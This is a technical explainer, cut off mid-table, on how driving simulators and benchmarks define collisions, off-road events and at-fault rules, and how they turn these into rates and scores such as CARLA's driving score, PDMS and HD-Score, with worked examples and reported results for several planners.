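Planning simulators usually represent each road user as a box and register a collision when the ego vehicle's box overlaps another. Motional's *nuPlan Planning Challenge*, the official rules of a contest held in nuPlan, uses this definition. An overlap usually lasts several frames, so the software counts it as one collision, estimates its severity from the first frame and ignores the struck road user for the rest of the drive. The rules allow one at-fault collision with an object such as a traffic cone, but none with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.

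Checking a few points on the car is simpler than comparing whole boxes, but it misses some contacts. If the corner of another car pokes into the ego vehicle's door, none of the ego vehicle's own corners lies inside the other car. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) uses a check of this kind, which tests the car's four corners and its centre against a map divided into 0.4-metre squares. The researchers compared its results with NAVSIM's official ones on 5,300 plans from scenes that their policy had failed. The check found 79% of the collisions and 63% of the off-road violations, and nearly all of its off-road errors were missed violations rather than false alarms. The coarse grid and the choice of points both contribute to the gap, and the collision check covers only vehicles. Even so, using the simpler check removed more than a third of the off-road violations from the count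 without any change in the driving.

Some tests also ignore light contact. An older CARLA benchmark, described in *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, counted a collision with a vehicle only if the impact exceeded a threshold, so a slow scrape along a parked car could go unrecorded.

Benchmarks also differ in how they distinguish collisions from off-road events. Gao and colleagues found that leaving the road accounted for 48% of the turns that six released models failed on HUGSIM. In 95% of those cases, the car had hit something in the static scene beside the road, which includes parked cars. CARLA's leaderboard has a separate category for collisions with fixed objects. The same driving may therefore produce a low collision count on one benchmark and a high one on another.

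### Leaving the road or the lane

Whether an off-road event counts as a failure depends largely on which part of the car has to cross the edge. For example, a hypothetical car 2 metres wide drives parallel to the edge of the road with its right side 0.4 metres over it. A test that requires the full footprint to stay on the road counts this as a failure. So does nuPlan, which allows a corner to be up to 0.3 metres outside because its boxes are slightly larger than the cars. A test of the car's centre point does not, because the centre is still 0.6 metres inside the edge. With an overhang of 0.2 metres, the car would also pass nuPlan's test.

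HUGSIM has no map of the road, so Gao and colleagues use the reconstructed ground. They count the car as off the road when less than half its footprint lies over the road surface. For a car parallel to a straight edge, this is as lenient as the centre-point test.

The map may also put the edge of the drivable area in the wrong place. When Gao and colleagues replayed recorded human drives on Odyssey, 11% of the turns failed because a corner of the car went up to 0.78 metres outside the drivable area. None of the cars touched anything. Odyssey's drivable area ends 1 to 6 metres inside the real kerb, so the drivers were still on the road.

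nuPlan also checks for driving into oncoming traffic by measuring how far the car's centre moves against the lane direction in one second. Up to 2 metres passes, more than 6 metres is a full violation, and anything in between counts as half a violation. A car that drives around a parked van at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres in that second and passes, while at 30 km/h it covers 8.3 metres and fails. Because the rule uses the centre point, a car can also stick out almost a metre into the oncoming lane indefinitely without a violation.

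Whether a test counts departures from the road or from the lane can change which planner does better. Gao and colleagues examined 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned. DrivoR's plans left the drivable area in 1.7% of them, compared with 9.8% for AutoVLA, a planner built on a language model. But DrivoR's plans broke the driving-direction rule in 5.2% of the samples and the lane-keeping rule in 8.0%, compared with 2.5% and 4.3% for AutoVLA.

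### Missing the route, stalling and breaking traffic rules

A policy can fail by leaving its route, for example by missing a turn, even if it doesn't crash. CARLA ends the drive when the car is more than 30 metres from its route, and HUGSIM does so at 10 metres. AlpaSim's limit is 4 metres to the side, slightly more than the width of a lane. Gao and colleagues point out that AlpaSim's route command sometimes signals a lane change on a motorway where the recorded driver stayed in lane. A policy that obeys the command can then exceed the 4-metre limit and be counted as failing.

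Tests have to count stalling as a failure because a car that stands still rarely causes a collision. In *Lao Siji*, unmodified openpilot, the driver-assistance model that the paper adapts, had the best no-collision score of seven models on HUGSIM but completed only about 22% of the route on average. The paper therefore leaves openpilot out of the ranking.

Tests differ widely in how long a car may wait. In CARLA, the drive ends after 180 seconds of simulated time without any action from the policy. Gao and colleagues stop a turn on HUGSIM when the car has stood still for 20 seconds. Motional's progress check fails a policy that makes 20% or less of the human driver's progress along the route, regardless of how long the car waits.

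CARLA also has a time limit for the whole route and another for scripted scenes that could block the car indefinitely. After four minutes in such a scene, the software releases the car and records a timeout. A policy that never pulls around an obstacle can therefore still finish the route, but the timeout counts against it.

To detect a red-light violation, the software needs the position of the stop line and the colour of the light when the car crossed it. CARLA has this information because it runs on a game engine that controls the lights. In a street reconstructed from recordings, someone must first label the lights and when they change. NAVSIM's second version includes a traffic-light check, but AlpaSim does not.

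### Counting the first event or every event

Suppose a car clips the kerb, bounces into a parked van and then drives through a red light. CARLA's leaderboard would count several infractions, because it records every one and keeps the drive going unless the car leaves its route, gets stuck or runs out of time. On AlpaSim, clipping the kerb is enough to set the score to zero, and later events can't change it. L5Kit, a software toolkit for driving research, also reports only one event. According to Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, its collision function stops at the first collision it finds.

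Counting every event can make one mistake look like several. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) trained a CARLA policy with and without a technique that prepares it for small steering errors. Without the technique, collisions with fixed objects and lane departures rose to 5.7 times their level with it. They report that this also led to more secondary collisions, which add to the total when every event is counted.

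Ending the drive at the first serious failure has the opposite problem, because it hides what the policy would have done next. On Odyssey, a collision doesn't end the drive, but leaving the route does. The released models that Gao and colleagues tested there never reached 16–40% of the turns. For seven out of ten of these turns, the drive had already ended because the model left the route, mostly at an earlier junction. If a policy often fails at the first junction, a low number of failures at the fourth is weak evidence of how it would drive there.

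### Deciding who caused a collision

As Dauner (2023) explains, nuPlan's closed-loop score penalises only at-fault collisions, which are those that the rules attribute to the ego vehicle, because most of the other road users do not react to it. Motional's rules divide collisions into five classes:

| Class | What happens | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped ego vehicle | The ego vehicle is standing still at the moment of contact | No |
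| Stopped road user | The ego vehicle hits something that is standing still | Yes |
| Front | The moving ego vehicle's front bumper hits a moving road user | Yes |
| Rear | A moving road user hits the ego vehicle from behind | No |
| Side | The ego vehicle and a moving road user touch at the side | Only if the ego vehicle is not fully inside one lane or lane connector |

Whether the policy is judged at fault depends on movement, the point of contact and the lane, but not on right of way or who could have avoided the crash.

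When a replayed car runs into the back of an ego vehicle that has braked early, nuPlan does not count the collision as the policy's fault. This is fair if there was a good reason to brake, but the same rule applies to a pointless emergency stop on a clear motorway, where a real driver behind might also have crashed. After the first contact, nuPlan ignores the struck road user, which matters because a replayed car keeps moving. In a simulator that lets boxes overlap, the car could pass through the ego vehicle and come out at the front, where a fresh check might register a front collision.

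Under these rules, the policy is never at fault for a collision that happens while the ego vehicle is stationary. That makes sense when the car is waiting in a queue, but much less sense when the policy has stopped it across a junction, in the path of a replayed lorry.

The policy is at fault for a side contact if the ego vehicle had one wheel over the lane line, even if the other car drifted too. If the ego vehicle was keeping to its lane and a neighbouring car drifted into it, the policy is not at fault.

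Published descriptions of the rule differ on junctions. Under Motional's wording, the ego vehicle is not at fault if it is fully inside a lane connector, the path linking two lanes across a junction. In Dauner's summary of the nuPlan rule, any side collision in an intersection is the ego vehicle's fault, and Dauner (2024) describes NAVSIM's rule in the same way. The difference matters when the ego vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic and an oncoming car hits its side. The policy has failed to give way, but under Motional's wording it would not be at fault if the ego vehicle had stayed fully inside the lane connector.

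Front and side contacts can also be hard to tell apart. L5Kit classifies a collision by whichever edge of the ego vehicle has the longest overlap with the other vehicle. If two cars clip corners with 0.5 metres of overlap along the ego vehicle's front and 0.6 metres along its side, L5Kit records a side collision. A slightly different angle would make it a front collision and, under rules like nuPlan's, could change who is at fault. The timing of the check also matters, since NAVSIM simulates motion at ten steps a second and a car travelling at 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres between steps.

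AlpaSim's rule seems stricter than nuPlan's about side contacts. *Lao Siji* reports at-fault collisions at the front and side of the ego vehicle, and it mentions no test of whether that vehicle was keeping to its lane. If there is no such test, a policy can fail on AlpaSim because a replayed car drifted into it, while the same contact would not count as at-fault under nuPlan's rule.

Gao and colleagues avoid some of these arguments by removing doubtful cases from the count. In their tests on AlpaSim and Odyssey, they drop a turn if a replayed vehicle drives into the ego vehicle, unless the ego vehicle was in an oncoming or crossing lane, because then the policy had put it in the other vehicle's way. This rule is closer to a judgement about right of way than nuPlan's. On both benchmarks, they also drop turns in which the ego vehicle runs into a slower vehicle before reaching the junction,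 since they want to measure turning rather than car-following. When they counted the removed contacts as failures, the best model on each benchmark stayed the same.

None of these rules separates a bad plan from bad execution. In one experiment, *Lao Siji* passed its policy's plans straight to AlpaSim's controller, and the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. When a plan required more braking than the brakes could provide, the controller tried to follow it by steering. The same policy never spun the car when an added software layer set the speed.

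### What goes wrong on the AlpaSim test

Sorting failures by cause can reveal differences that don't show up in an overall score. In CARLA, Holtz and colleagues separate static infractions, such as hitting a fixed object or leaving the lane, from dynamic ones, such as hitting another road user or running a red light. Static infractions mostly reflect steering, and dynamic ones mostly reflect speed. Two versions of their planner succeeded on similar shares of the routes, 57.4% and 56.2%, but the version with the lower success rate had almost three times as many static infractions and about an eighth fewer dynamic ones.

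*Lao Siji* makes a similar division for the 433-scene AlpaSim test, assigning one cause to every scene that scored zero. Lateral failures are those in which the ego vehicle left the road or its route. Front collisions are those for which it was at fault, and the last group contains side contacts and endings that the researchers could not classify.

| Model | Lateral failures | Front collisions | Other | Scenes with a score of zero |
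|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without closed-loop training* | | | | |
| UniAD | 236 | 65 | 48 | 349 |
| AutoVLA | 189 | 50 | 60 | 299 |
| DrivoR | 140 | 55 | 22 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 127 | 36 | 82 | 245 |
| openpilot | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| openpilot, further trained on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| *With closed-loop training* | | | | |
| py123d_garage | 29 | 31 | 3 | 63 |
| Lao Siji (average of three training runs) | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |

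Without closed-loop training, lateral failures outnumber front collisions by 2.5 to 3.8 times. The "other" group is large for some models, but even if every failure in it were really a front collision, lateral failures would still be more common for all six models.

With closed-loop training, lateral failures and front collisions are about equally common. For Lao Siji, this is because lateral failures fell from 56 to 16 after the model had learned from human recordings, while front collisions stayed at 15. This is expected, since the training corrected only the car's path and never taught it to slow down.

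The front-collision count also depends heavily on software outside the learned plan. Lao Siji's speed layer includes a rule that slows the car according to the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead. With that rule and two minor challenge-specific rules switched off, front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76, while lateral failures rose only from 16 to 19.

There are two reasons to be careful with the upper half of the table. For UniAD, AutoVLA, DrivoR and WA-JEPA, *Lao Siji* acknowledges that the results reflect unfamiliarity with the simulator as much as planning. Models that leave the road early also have less time to meet other traffic, so their front-collision counts may be lower than if they had stayed on the road.

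The remaining front collisions are mostly at junctions. Lao Siji had 44 of them across three training runs. Ten happened in left turns, nine of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. Another 12 happened while the car was stopping or setting off at a stop line, eight of them with crossing traffic. Twelve more happened in right turns, seven of them with stationary vehicles. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of the collisions, and in 31 of these the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. Many of these failures look like a car going too soon, although the replayed traffic could not slow down to let it through.

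### Failures that go uncounted

A test that doesn't check traffic lights registers a red-light violation only when it causes another failure, such as a crash with crossing traffic. A policy that runs a red light through a gap in traffic gets the same score as one that had a green light. Some of Lao Siji's collisions at stop lines may have begun with a red light, but the scoring cannot show how many.

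In CARLA, Holtz and colleagues' strongest planner, BevAD, succeeded on 72.7% of Bench2Drive's routes. They found red-light infractions in 19% of its unsuccessful drives, or about one in twenty of all its drives. In one kind of scene, BevAD waited for pedestrians to cross and then drove on although the light was still red. A test that checked only for collisions and road edges would have counted this as good driving.

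A narrow test can reasonably ignore red-light violations. Gao and colleagues do not count them as failures because they want to know whether a policy can steer through a junction, so their pass rates do not measure the share of turns that a policy completes legally.

The test also lets cars cross lane markings, as long as they stay on the road and take the correct exit. Human drivers often cross a line to get around a parked car, so counting every crossing would penalise normal driving. But a policy also passes if it cuts the corner of a left turn through the oncoming lane while that lane is empty. HUGSIM has no lane map, so the software can't tell which lane the car is in.

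## How are collisions and off-road events turned into rates and scores?

A simulated test produces a log of events, for example eight collisions, three road departures and a dozen unfinished routes. Researchers divide the number of failures by the number of scenes, routes or kilometres to get a rate, or compute a combined score that also gives credit for progress. Two reasonable measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

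### Failures per scene, per route and per kilometre

Suppose a policy attempts 50 routes and drives 40 kilometres in total. It has eight collisions, three on one route and the other five on separate routes, so six routes have at least one collision.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routes with a collision | 6 / 50 | 12% |
| Collisions per route | 8 / 50 | 0.16 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8 / 40 | 0.2 |
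| Average distance between collisions | 40 / 8 | 5 km |

The share of routes with a collision does not reflect repeat collisions on the same route. If a test ends every drive at its first failure, the share of routes with a failure equals the number of failures per route. The same calculation works for scenes, and *Lao Siji*'s count of zero-score scenes on AlpaSim is an example.

A rate per route depends on route length. One collision in ten routes means one every 2 kilometres if each route is 200 metres long, but one every 100 kilometres if each is 10 kilometres long. Rates per kilometre remove this effect, though they can't correct for differences in difficulty between tests. CARLA's leaderboard reports overall infraction counts per kilometre.

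A collision rate should use the distance the car actually drove, not the planned distance. Dividing total collisions by total kilometres is also more reliable than averaging the rates of individual drives. A drive that ends in a crash after 100 metres has a rate of ten collisions per kilometre, and a few such drives would dominate the average.

Some collision rates are calculated from plans that are never driven. In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sample six plans for each recorded situation and average the collision and off-road rates over all six. For closed-loop drives in AlpaSim, they report progress, three safety measures and two distances separately.

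The success rate is the share of routes that the policy finishes without a counted infraction. A policy can't raise it by standing still, since an unfinished route is not a success. But running a stop sign and running over a pedestrian have the same effect on the rate, since either one makes the route a failure.

### Static and dynamic infraction rates

The static and dynamic infractions that Holtz and colleagues distinguish become rates when divided by the number of routes. In the formulas, "layout" stands for collisions with fixed objects and "actor" for collisions with other road users:

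$$IR_s = \frac{N_{\text{layout}} + N_{\text{lane}}}{N_{\text{routes}}},\qquad IR_d = \frac{N_{\text{actor}} + N_{\text{red}} + N_{\text{stop}}}{N_{\text{routes}}}$$

They calculated both for four versions of their planner on Bench2Drive. Two versions predict a single plan directly, and two generate one from random noise by diffusion. Within each pair, one outputs timed waypoints and the other outputs path and speed separately.

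| Planner | Output | Driving score | Success rate | $IR_s$ | $IR_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Timed waypoints | 77.2 | 51.7% | 0.185 | 0.505 |
| Direct | Path and speed | 82.6 | 57.4% | 0.055 | 0.447 |
| Diffusion | Timed waypoints | 80.7 | 56.2% | 0.147 | 0.391 |
| Diffusion | Path and speed | 81.8 | 59.4% | 0.094 | 0.423 |

Separating path from speed reduced static infractions for both kinds of planner, and diffusion reduced dynamic infractions with either type of output. A static infraction rate of 0.055 is about 12 infractions over the benchmark's 220 routes.

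Of the two planners with separate path and speed, the direct one has the higher driving score and the diffusion one has the higher success rate. Holtz and colleagues attribute this to route completion, which is 1.6% lower for the diffusion planner because it is less likely to commit an infraction to make progress. The difference in driving score is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation they report for either planner, but their explanation shows how a score that rewards progress can favour the less careful policy.

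### Time to collision

A drive without a collision can still be dangerous. Time to collision (TTC) is a common measure of near misses. For a car following another, it is the gap $g$ divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

If the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s, 10 metres behind a car moving at 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. At a distance of 4 metres, it would be 0.8 seconds. Testers set a threshold, say one second, and count any TTC below it as a near miss.

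The time-to-collision (TTC) calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. A car that passes a cyclist at 60 km/h with 20 centimetres to spare is never on a collision course, so TTC doesn't register the danger. It also registers little when the ego vehicle hardly moves.

### CARLA's driving score

CARLA's driving score for route $i$ is $R_iP_i$, where $R_i$ is the percentage of the route completed and $P_i$ is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The maximum score is 100.

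The leaderboard has used two formulas for the penalty. In version 2.0, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set out, every infraction multiplied the penalty by a factor $p_j$. Version 2.1 replaced this product with a sum in the denominator:

$$P_i^{2.0} = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}},\qquad P_i^{2.1} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_{ij}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ on route $i$.

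| Infraction | Factor $p_j$ (2.0) | Coefficient $c_j$ (2.1) | Penalty after one infraction (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Red light, failure to yield to an emergency vehicle, or scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

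Each penalty for driving too slowly is at most as large as the penalty for running a red light, but the software can apply one after each quarter of the route.

The two versions give almost the same penalty after a single infraction but diverge when infractions repeat. Three collisions with vehicles give a penalty of 0.22 in version 2.0 and 0.32 in version 2.1. CARLA therefore advises against comparing results between versions. Its example result file, which appears with both versions, shows a penalty of 0.8 for running one red light. That matches neither formula, so anyone checking an implementation should use the formulas rather than the example.

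CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had found they could score higher by ending a drive early. Suppose a policy hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. Under version 2.0, it scores 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 if it stops after 2 kilometres, but only 0.6 if it finishes. Under version 2.1, it scores 8.3 if it stops after 2 kilometres and 12.5 if it finishes. With a steady infraction rate, the score under the new formula always rises with distance.

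A policy can still score higher by stopping before a particular hazard than by continuing. A policy that has driven 9 of 10 kilometres without an infraction has 90 points, and if it then hits a pedestrian and finishes the route, it ends with 50. Stopping is arguably the right choice there. But a policy that drives perfectly for half the route and then stops for no reason also scores 50, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the policy hit a pedestrian.

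The software lowers the penalty multiplier by the percentage of the route driven off the road instead of applying a fixed coefficient. This cancels the credit for covering that distance. Events that end the drive lower the score mainly because the policy gets no credit for the rest of the route.

The overall score is the average of the route scores and can't be calculated from average completion and average penalty alone. For example, a route completed in full with a penalty of 0.5 scores 50, and one completed to 20% without infractions scores 20. The overall score is 35, but multiplying the average completion of 60% by the average penalty of 0.75 would give 45.

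### The scores of NAVSIM, HUGSIM and AlpaSim

NAVSIM's first version scores a four-second plan with

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 after a collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it does not. A zero in either term makes the whole score zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1. A safe, comfortable plan with a progress score of 0.8 gets 0.92. The same plan would get 0.5 if it failed the TTC check and 0 if it left the road.

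The gates explain much of the difference between planners. On NAVSIM, BevAD scored 86.6 out of 100 and UniAD scored 83.4. Their no-collision scores were nearly equal, at 98.1 and 97.8, but BevAD stayed on the road in 95.3% of its plans and UniAD in 91.9%.

The second version keeps this structure, adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and includes lane keeping in the weighted average. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure as a combination of hard safety constraints and soft objectives for driving quality.

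HUGSIM applies the same idea at every time step $t$ of a closed-loop drive, then multiplies the average by the share of the route completed, $R_c$:

$$\text{HD-Score} = R_c\times\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{NC}_t\,\text{DAC}_t\,\frac{w_1\text{TTC}_t + w_2\text{C}_t}{w_1+w_2}$$

A short trip off the road sets only those moments to zero, so it costs far less than on NAVSIM.

An average HD-Score can hide large differences between easy and hard scenes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared the planner DrivoR with a version trained by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the cars. On HUGSIM, the self-play version scored 38.5 out of 100 and the original scored 35.7. But the advantage came almost entirely from scenes of medium difficulty, where the self-play version scored 51.9 against 34.6. In the most extreme scenes it scored lower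 than the original, 21.6 against 32.5.

AlpaSim's scene score is the simplest. With $p$ as the ego vehicle's progress divided by that of the recorded driver,

$$S = \begin{cases}0 & \text{after an at-fault collision, road departure or route exit}\\ \min(p/0.8,\,1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A policy that travels 60% as far as the human scores 0.75, and one that travels at least 80% as far scores 1. The benchmark result is the average score over scenes.

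For a good policy, this average is close to the share of scenes without a failure. Lao Siji had about 35 zeros in 433 scenes, so it would have scored 0.918 with full marks in the rest. It scored 0.907, so slow progress lowered its score by only about 0.011. WA-JEPA and openpilot had nearly the same number of zeros, 245 and 247, but scored 0.331 and 0.377, so most of the difference in their scores came from progress.

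The challenge's private leaderboard uses another measure, the Policy Capability Score. It comes from item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates. *Lao Siji* reports a score of 2497 and third place. The score is useful for ranking, but it can't be converted into crashes per kilometre.

### One drive under each score

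In a hypothetical one-kilometre drive, the policy finishes at the same pace as a human driver and makes only two errors. On a bend halfway along, the whole car runs onto a flat verge for 20 metres without touching anything. Later, it drives through a red light with no other traffic nearby.

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Failure | The policy committed infractions |
| CARLA 2.0 | About 69 of 100 | Red light: 0.70; off-road driving: about 2% |
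| CARLA 2.1 | About 70 of 100 | Red light: 0.71; off-road driving: about 2% |
| NAVSIM, plan on the bend | 0 | The plan leaves the drivable area |
| NAVSIM, plan at the red light | 1 in version 1, 0 in version 2 | Only version 2 checks the light |
| HUGSIM | About 0.98 of 1 | About 2% of the moments score zero, and the score has no term for red lights |
| AlpaSim | 0 | The car left the road |

Now suppose the car stays on the road at the bend but clips a parked car. CARLA's version 2.1 lowers the score from about 70 to 48. HUGSIM's score falls to about half if the contact ends the drive there. AlpaSim's score stays at zero, so a harmless trip over the grass and a crash get the same score.

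The penalties reflect the designers' judgement of how bad each event is, not data on injuries or repair costs. A reader who disagrees with that judgement needs the separate counts for each type of event.

### Failures that hide one another

Counts of one kind of failure depend on how often other kinds end the drive first. Suppose a test consists of 100 one-kilometre drives, each ending at the first serious failure. Policy A never leaves the road and has a 20% chance of a collision in each kilometre, spread evenly along the route. It records 20 collisions on average.

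Policy B has the same collision risk, but in 50 of the drives it leaves the road at the halfway point unless it has already crashed. The other 50 drives produce about ten collisions. An even risk of 20% per kilometre means a rate of $\lambda = -\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ per kilometre driven, so the chance of a crash in the first half kilometre is

$$1 - e^{-0.5\lambda} \approx 10.6\%$$

The shortened drives therefore add about five collisions, for a total of 15. Policy B appears to crash 25% less often, although it is no better at avoiding other vehicles and leaves the road about 45 times.

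Dividing collisions by distance corrects the comparison in this case. After accounting for drives cut short by a crash, Policy A covers about 90 kilometres and Policy B about 68, so both have 0.22 collisions per kilometre.

The per-kilometre correction fails if the danger is concentrated in one place. Suppose all the collision risk lies at a junction 900 metres into the route. Policy A still has 20 collisions, or 0.20 per kilometre. Policy B reaches the junction only 50 times and has ten collisions, or 0.14 per kilometre. Its rate is lower because it drives many kilometres on runs that never reach the junction. The fair measure here is collisions per arrival at the junction, which is 20% for both policies.

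Improving one skill can also make another look worse. If Policy B's developers stopped it from leaving the road, its collision count would rise from 15 to 20 with no change in how it deals with traffic.

### How stalling improves a safety score

A policy can also avoid danger by hardly driving. In *Lao Siji*'s HUGSIM results, the stalling openpilot model had the best no-collision score (0.819) and the best time-to-collision (TTC) score (0.792). WA-JEPA, which had the highest overall HD-Score, had a lower no-collision score (0.779) and a lower TTC score (0.718).

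But openpilot completed only 0.217 of the route on average, compared with 0.539 for WA-JEPA. To adjust for this, we can divide each model's shortfall from a perfect no-collision score by its route completion. This gives 0.83 for openpilot and 0.41 for WA-JEPA, so openpilot did about twice as badly for the distance it covered. This adjustment is rough because the scenes differ in length and danger.

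Because the HD-Score multiplies by route completion, openpilot drops to last place with 0.182, against 0.461 for WA-JEPA. The multiplication rightly penalizes a policy that stalls on a clear road, but it also penalizes one that correctly stops when the road is blocked.

### Failure-boundary profiles

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, argue that CARLA's driving score mixes up whether a policy attempts a manoeuvre and whether it can carry it out. To separate the two, they build families of scenes that vary only one measured factor. In one family, two parked cars narrow a corridor in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to fully closed. They label a corridor as blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 metres, a threshold that allows for the ego vehicle's 1.84-metre width, its mirrors and a safety margin. They run each policy three times at every width.

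For each width $x$, they estimate

$$P_{\text{go}}(x)=\Pr(\text{attempt}\mid x),\qquad P_{\text{clean}}(x)=\Pr(\text{pass without contact}\mid x)$$

The two curves are called commitment and competence. Each curve's failure boundary is the width at which it crosses one half. When runs at the same width have mixed outcomes, the boundary is usually found by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve. Otherwise, it is the midpoint between the neighbouring widths where the result changes.

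TFv6, a planner that uses a camera, a laser scanner and radar, stops attempting corridors narrower than 2.82 metres (its commitment boundary), which is almost exactly the width below which it can no longer get through (its competence boundary, 2.84 metres). SimLingo attempts every width, even the closed corridor, but reliably passes without contact only from 3.38 metres. BridgeDrive, which plans by diffusion, also attempts every width and pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres.

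The driving scores on the blocked widths hardly reflect these differences:

| Policy | Stops in 12 runs | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 |

A policy can score higher by forcing its way through than by stopping. A car that stops correctly after 40% of the route gets about 40 points, while one that pushes past, hits one vehicle and finishes the route gets about 59. The score doesn't consistently reward this behaviour, since BridgeDrive never stops and has the lowest score in the table. The table supports a narrower criticism, that readers can't tell from the driving score whether a policy stops.

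The same problem appears in a second family of scenes, where a vending machine sticks out into the lane but always leaves enough room to pass, so stopping is unnecessary. The rule-based expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, while TransFuser++ passed cleanly in eight, did not pass in 25 and touched the machine in three. The expert still scored higher, 63.5 to 50.8, largely because failing to pass reduces route completion so much.

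Bulat and colleagues summarise the profiles as decision accuracy, the average of two rates:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac12\big[\Pr(\text{clean pass}\mid\text{passable}) + \Pr(\text{stop}\mid\text{blocked})\big]$$

A policy that always stops gets a DA of 0.5, and one that never stops gets at most 0.5. The reported DA is an average over the corridor and two families of left turns across oncoming traffic, where a gap too short to use counts as "blocked". The expert scores 0.74, TFv6 0.60, TransFuser++ 0.49 and BridgeDrive 0.26. Yet BridgeDrive's average driving score on the same families is 71.8, above TransFuser++'s 59.5.

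The left turns also show that a policy that stops for a parked car may not wait for a moving one. TransFuser++ stopped at every blocked corridor but never waited in the 29 cases where the gap was too short. TFv6 waited in six of those cases and the expert in 13.

Decision accuracy can also rise while one kind of decision gets worse. When Bulat and colleagues applied their method to a warehouse robot, retraining raised its decision accuracy from 0.34 to 0.50. The retrained robot passed through every usable gap without contact, but it no longer stopped at any blocked one. This change is visible only when the rates for usable and blocked gaps are both reported.

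The labels depend on limits set by convention. A gap of 2.07 metres is wider than the car but still counts as blocked, and the rule for a usable gap in traffic includes a safety margin of half a second. When the researchers varied these limits, the best and worst policies kept their ranks but those in the middle changed order. The summary also rests on only three families, with three runs per variant. The summary is better evidence that SimLingo and BridgeDrive don't stop when they should than that TFv6 is safer than PlanT 2.0, whose best version scored 0.56.

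### The numbers needed to judge safety

A reader needs at least four numbers: at-fault collisions, off-road events, kilometres driven and the share of the planned distance completed. The first three give the failure rates, and the fourth shows whether the policy drove the distance it was meant to. In the example of 100 one-kilometre drives, Policy A has 20 collisions, no off-road events, 90 kilometres and 90% completion. Policy B has 15 collisions, 45 off-road events, 68 kilometres and 68% completion. Policy B has fewer collisions, but its off-road events and lower completion mean it should not be called safer.

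Test results should list collisions with pedestrians and cyclists separately. The collision count depends on the test's rule for assigning fault. If the test includes situations where the car should stop or wait, the results should also give the share of those situations in which it did.

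## Why do small imitation errors grow during a drive?

A behaviour-cloned policy's small errors can carry the car into situations that the training data hardly cover, where further errors are more likely. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the usual explanation when a policy matches recorded drives closely but then runs off the road. How fast the errors grow depends mainly on whether the policy can steer back.

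### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restated this result as a short theorem that follows from a simple argument.

Split a drive into $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the situations that the expert's own driving produces, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these chances over the drive. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it is in exactly the situations that the expert would have been in. The chance that the first disagreement comes at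 step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on the argument assumes the worst, which is that this step and all later ones, $T-t+1$ in total, each cost 1 more than they would have cost the expert. Adding up over every possible time of the first disagreement gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The second inequality replaces $T-t+1$ with $T$, as if every error came at the very start.

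Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, and a drive has 200 steps, or ten seconds at 20 decisions a second. About 18% of drives will have at least one error ($1-0.999^{200}$). If every step from the first error on is bad, the average number of bad steps per drive is $\sum_{t=1}^{200}(1-0.999^t)$, or about 19, compared with 0.2 if each error affected only its own step.

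| Steps in the drive | Drives with an error | Bad steps if each error spoils one step | Bad steps if all steps from the first error on are bad | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
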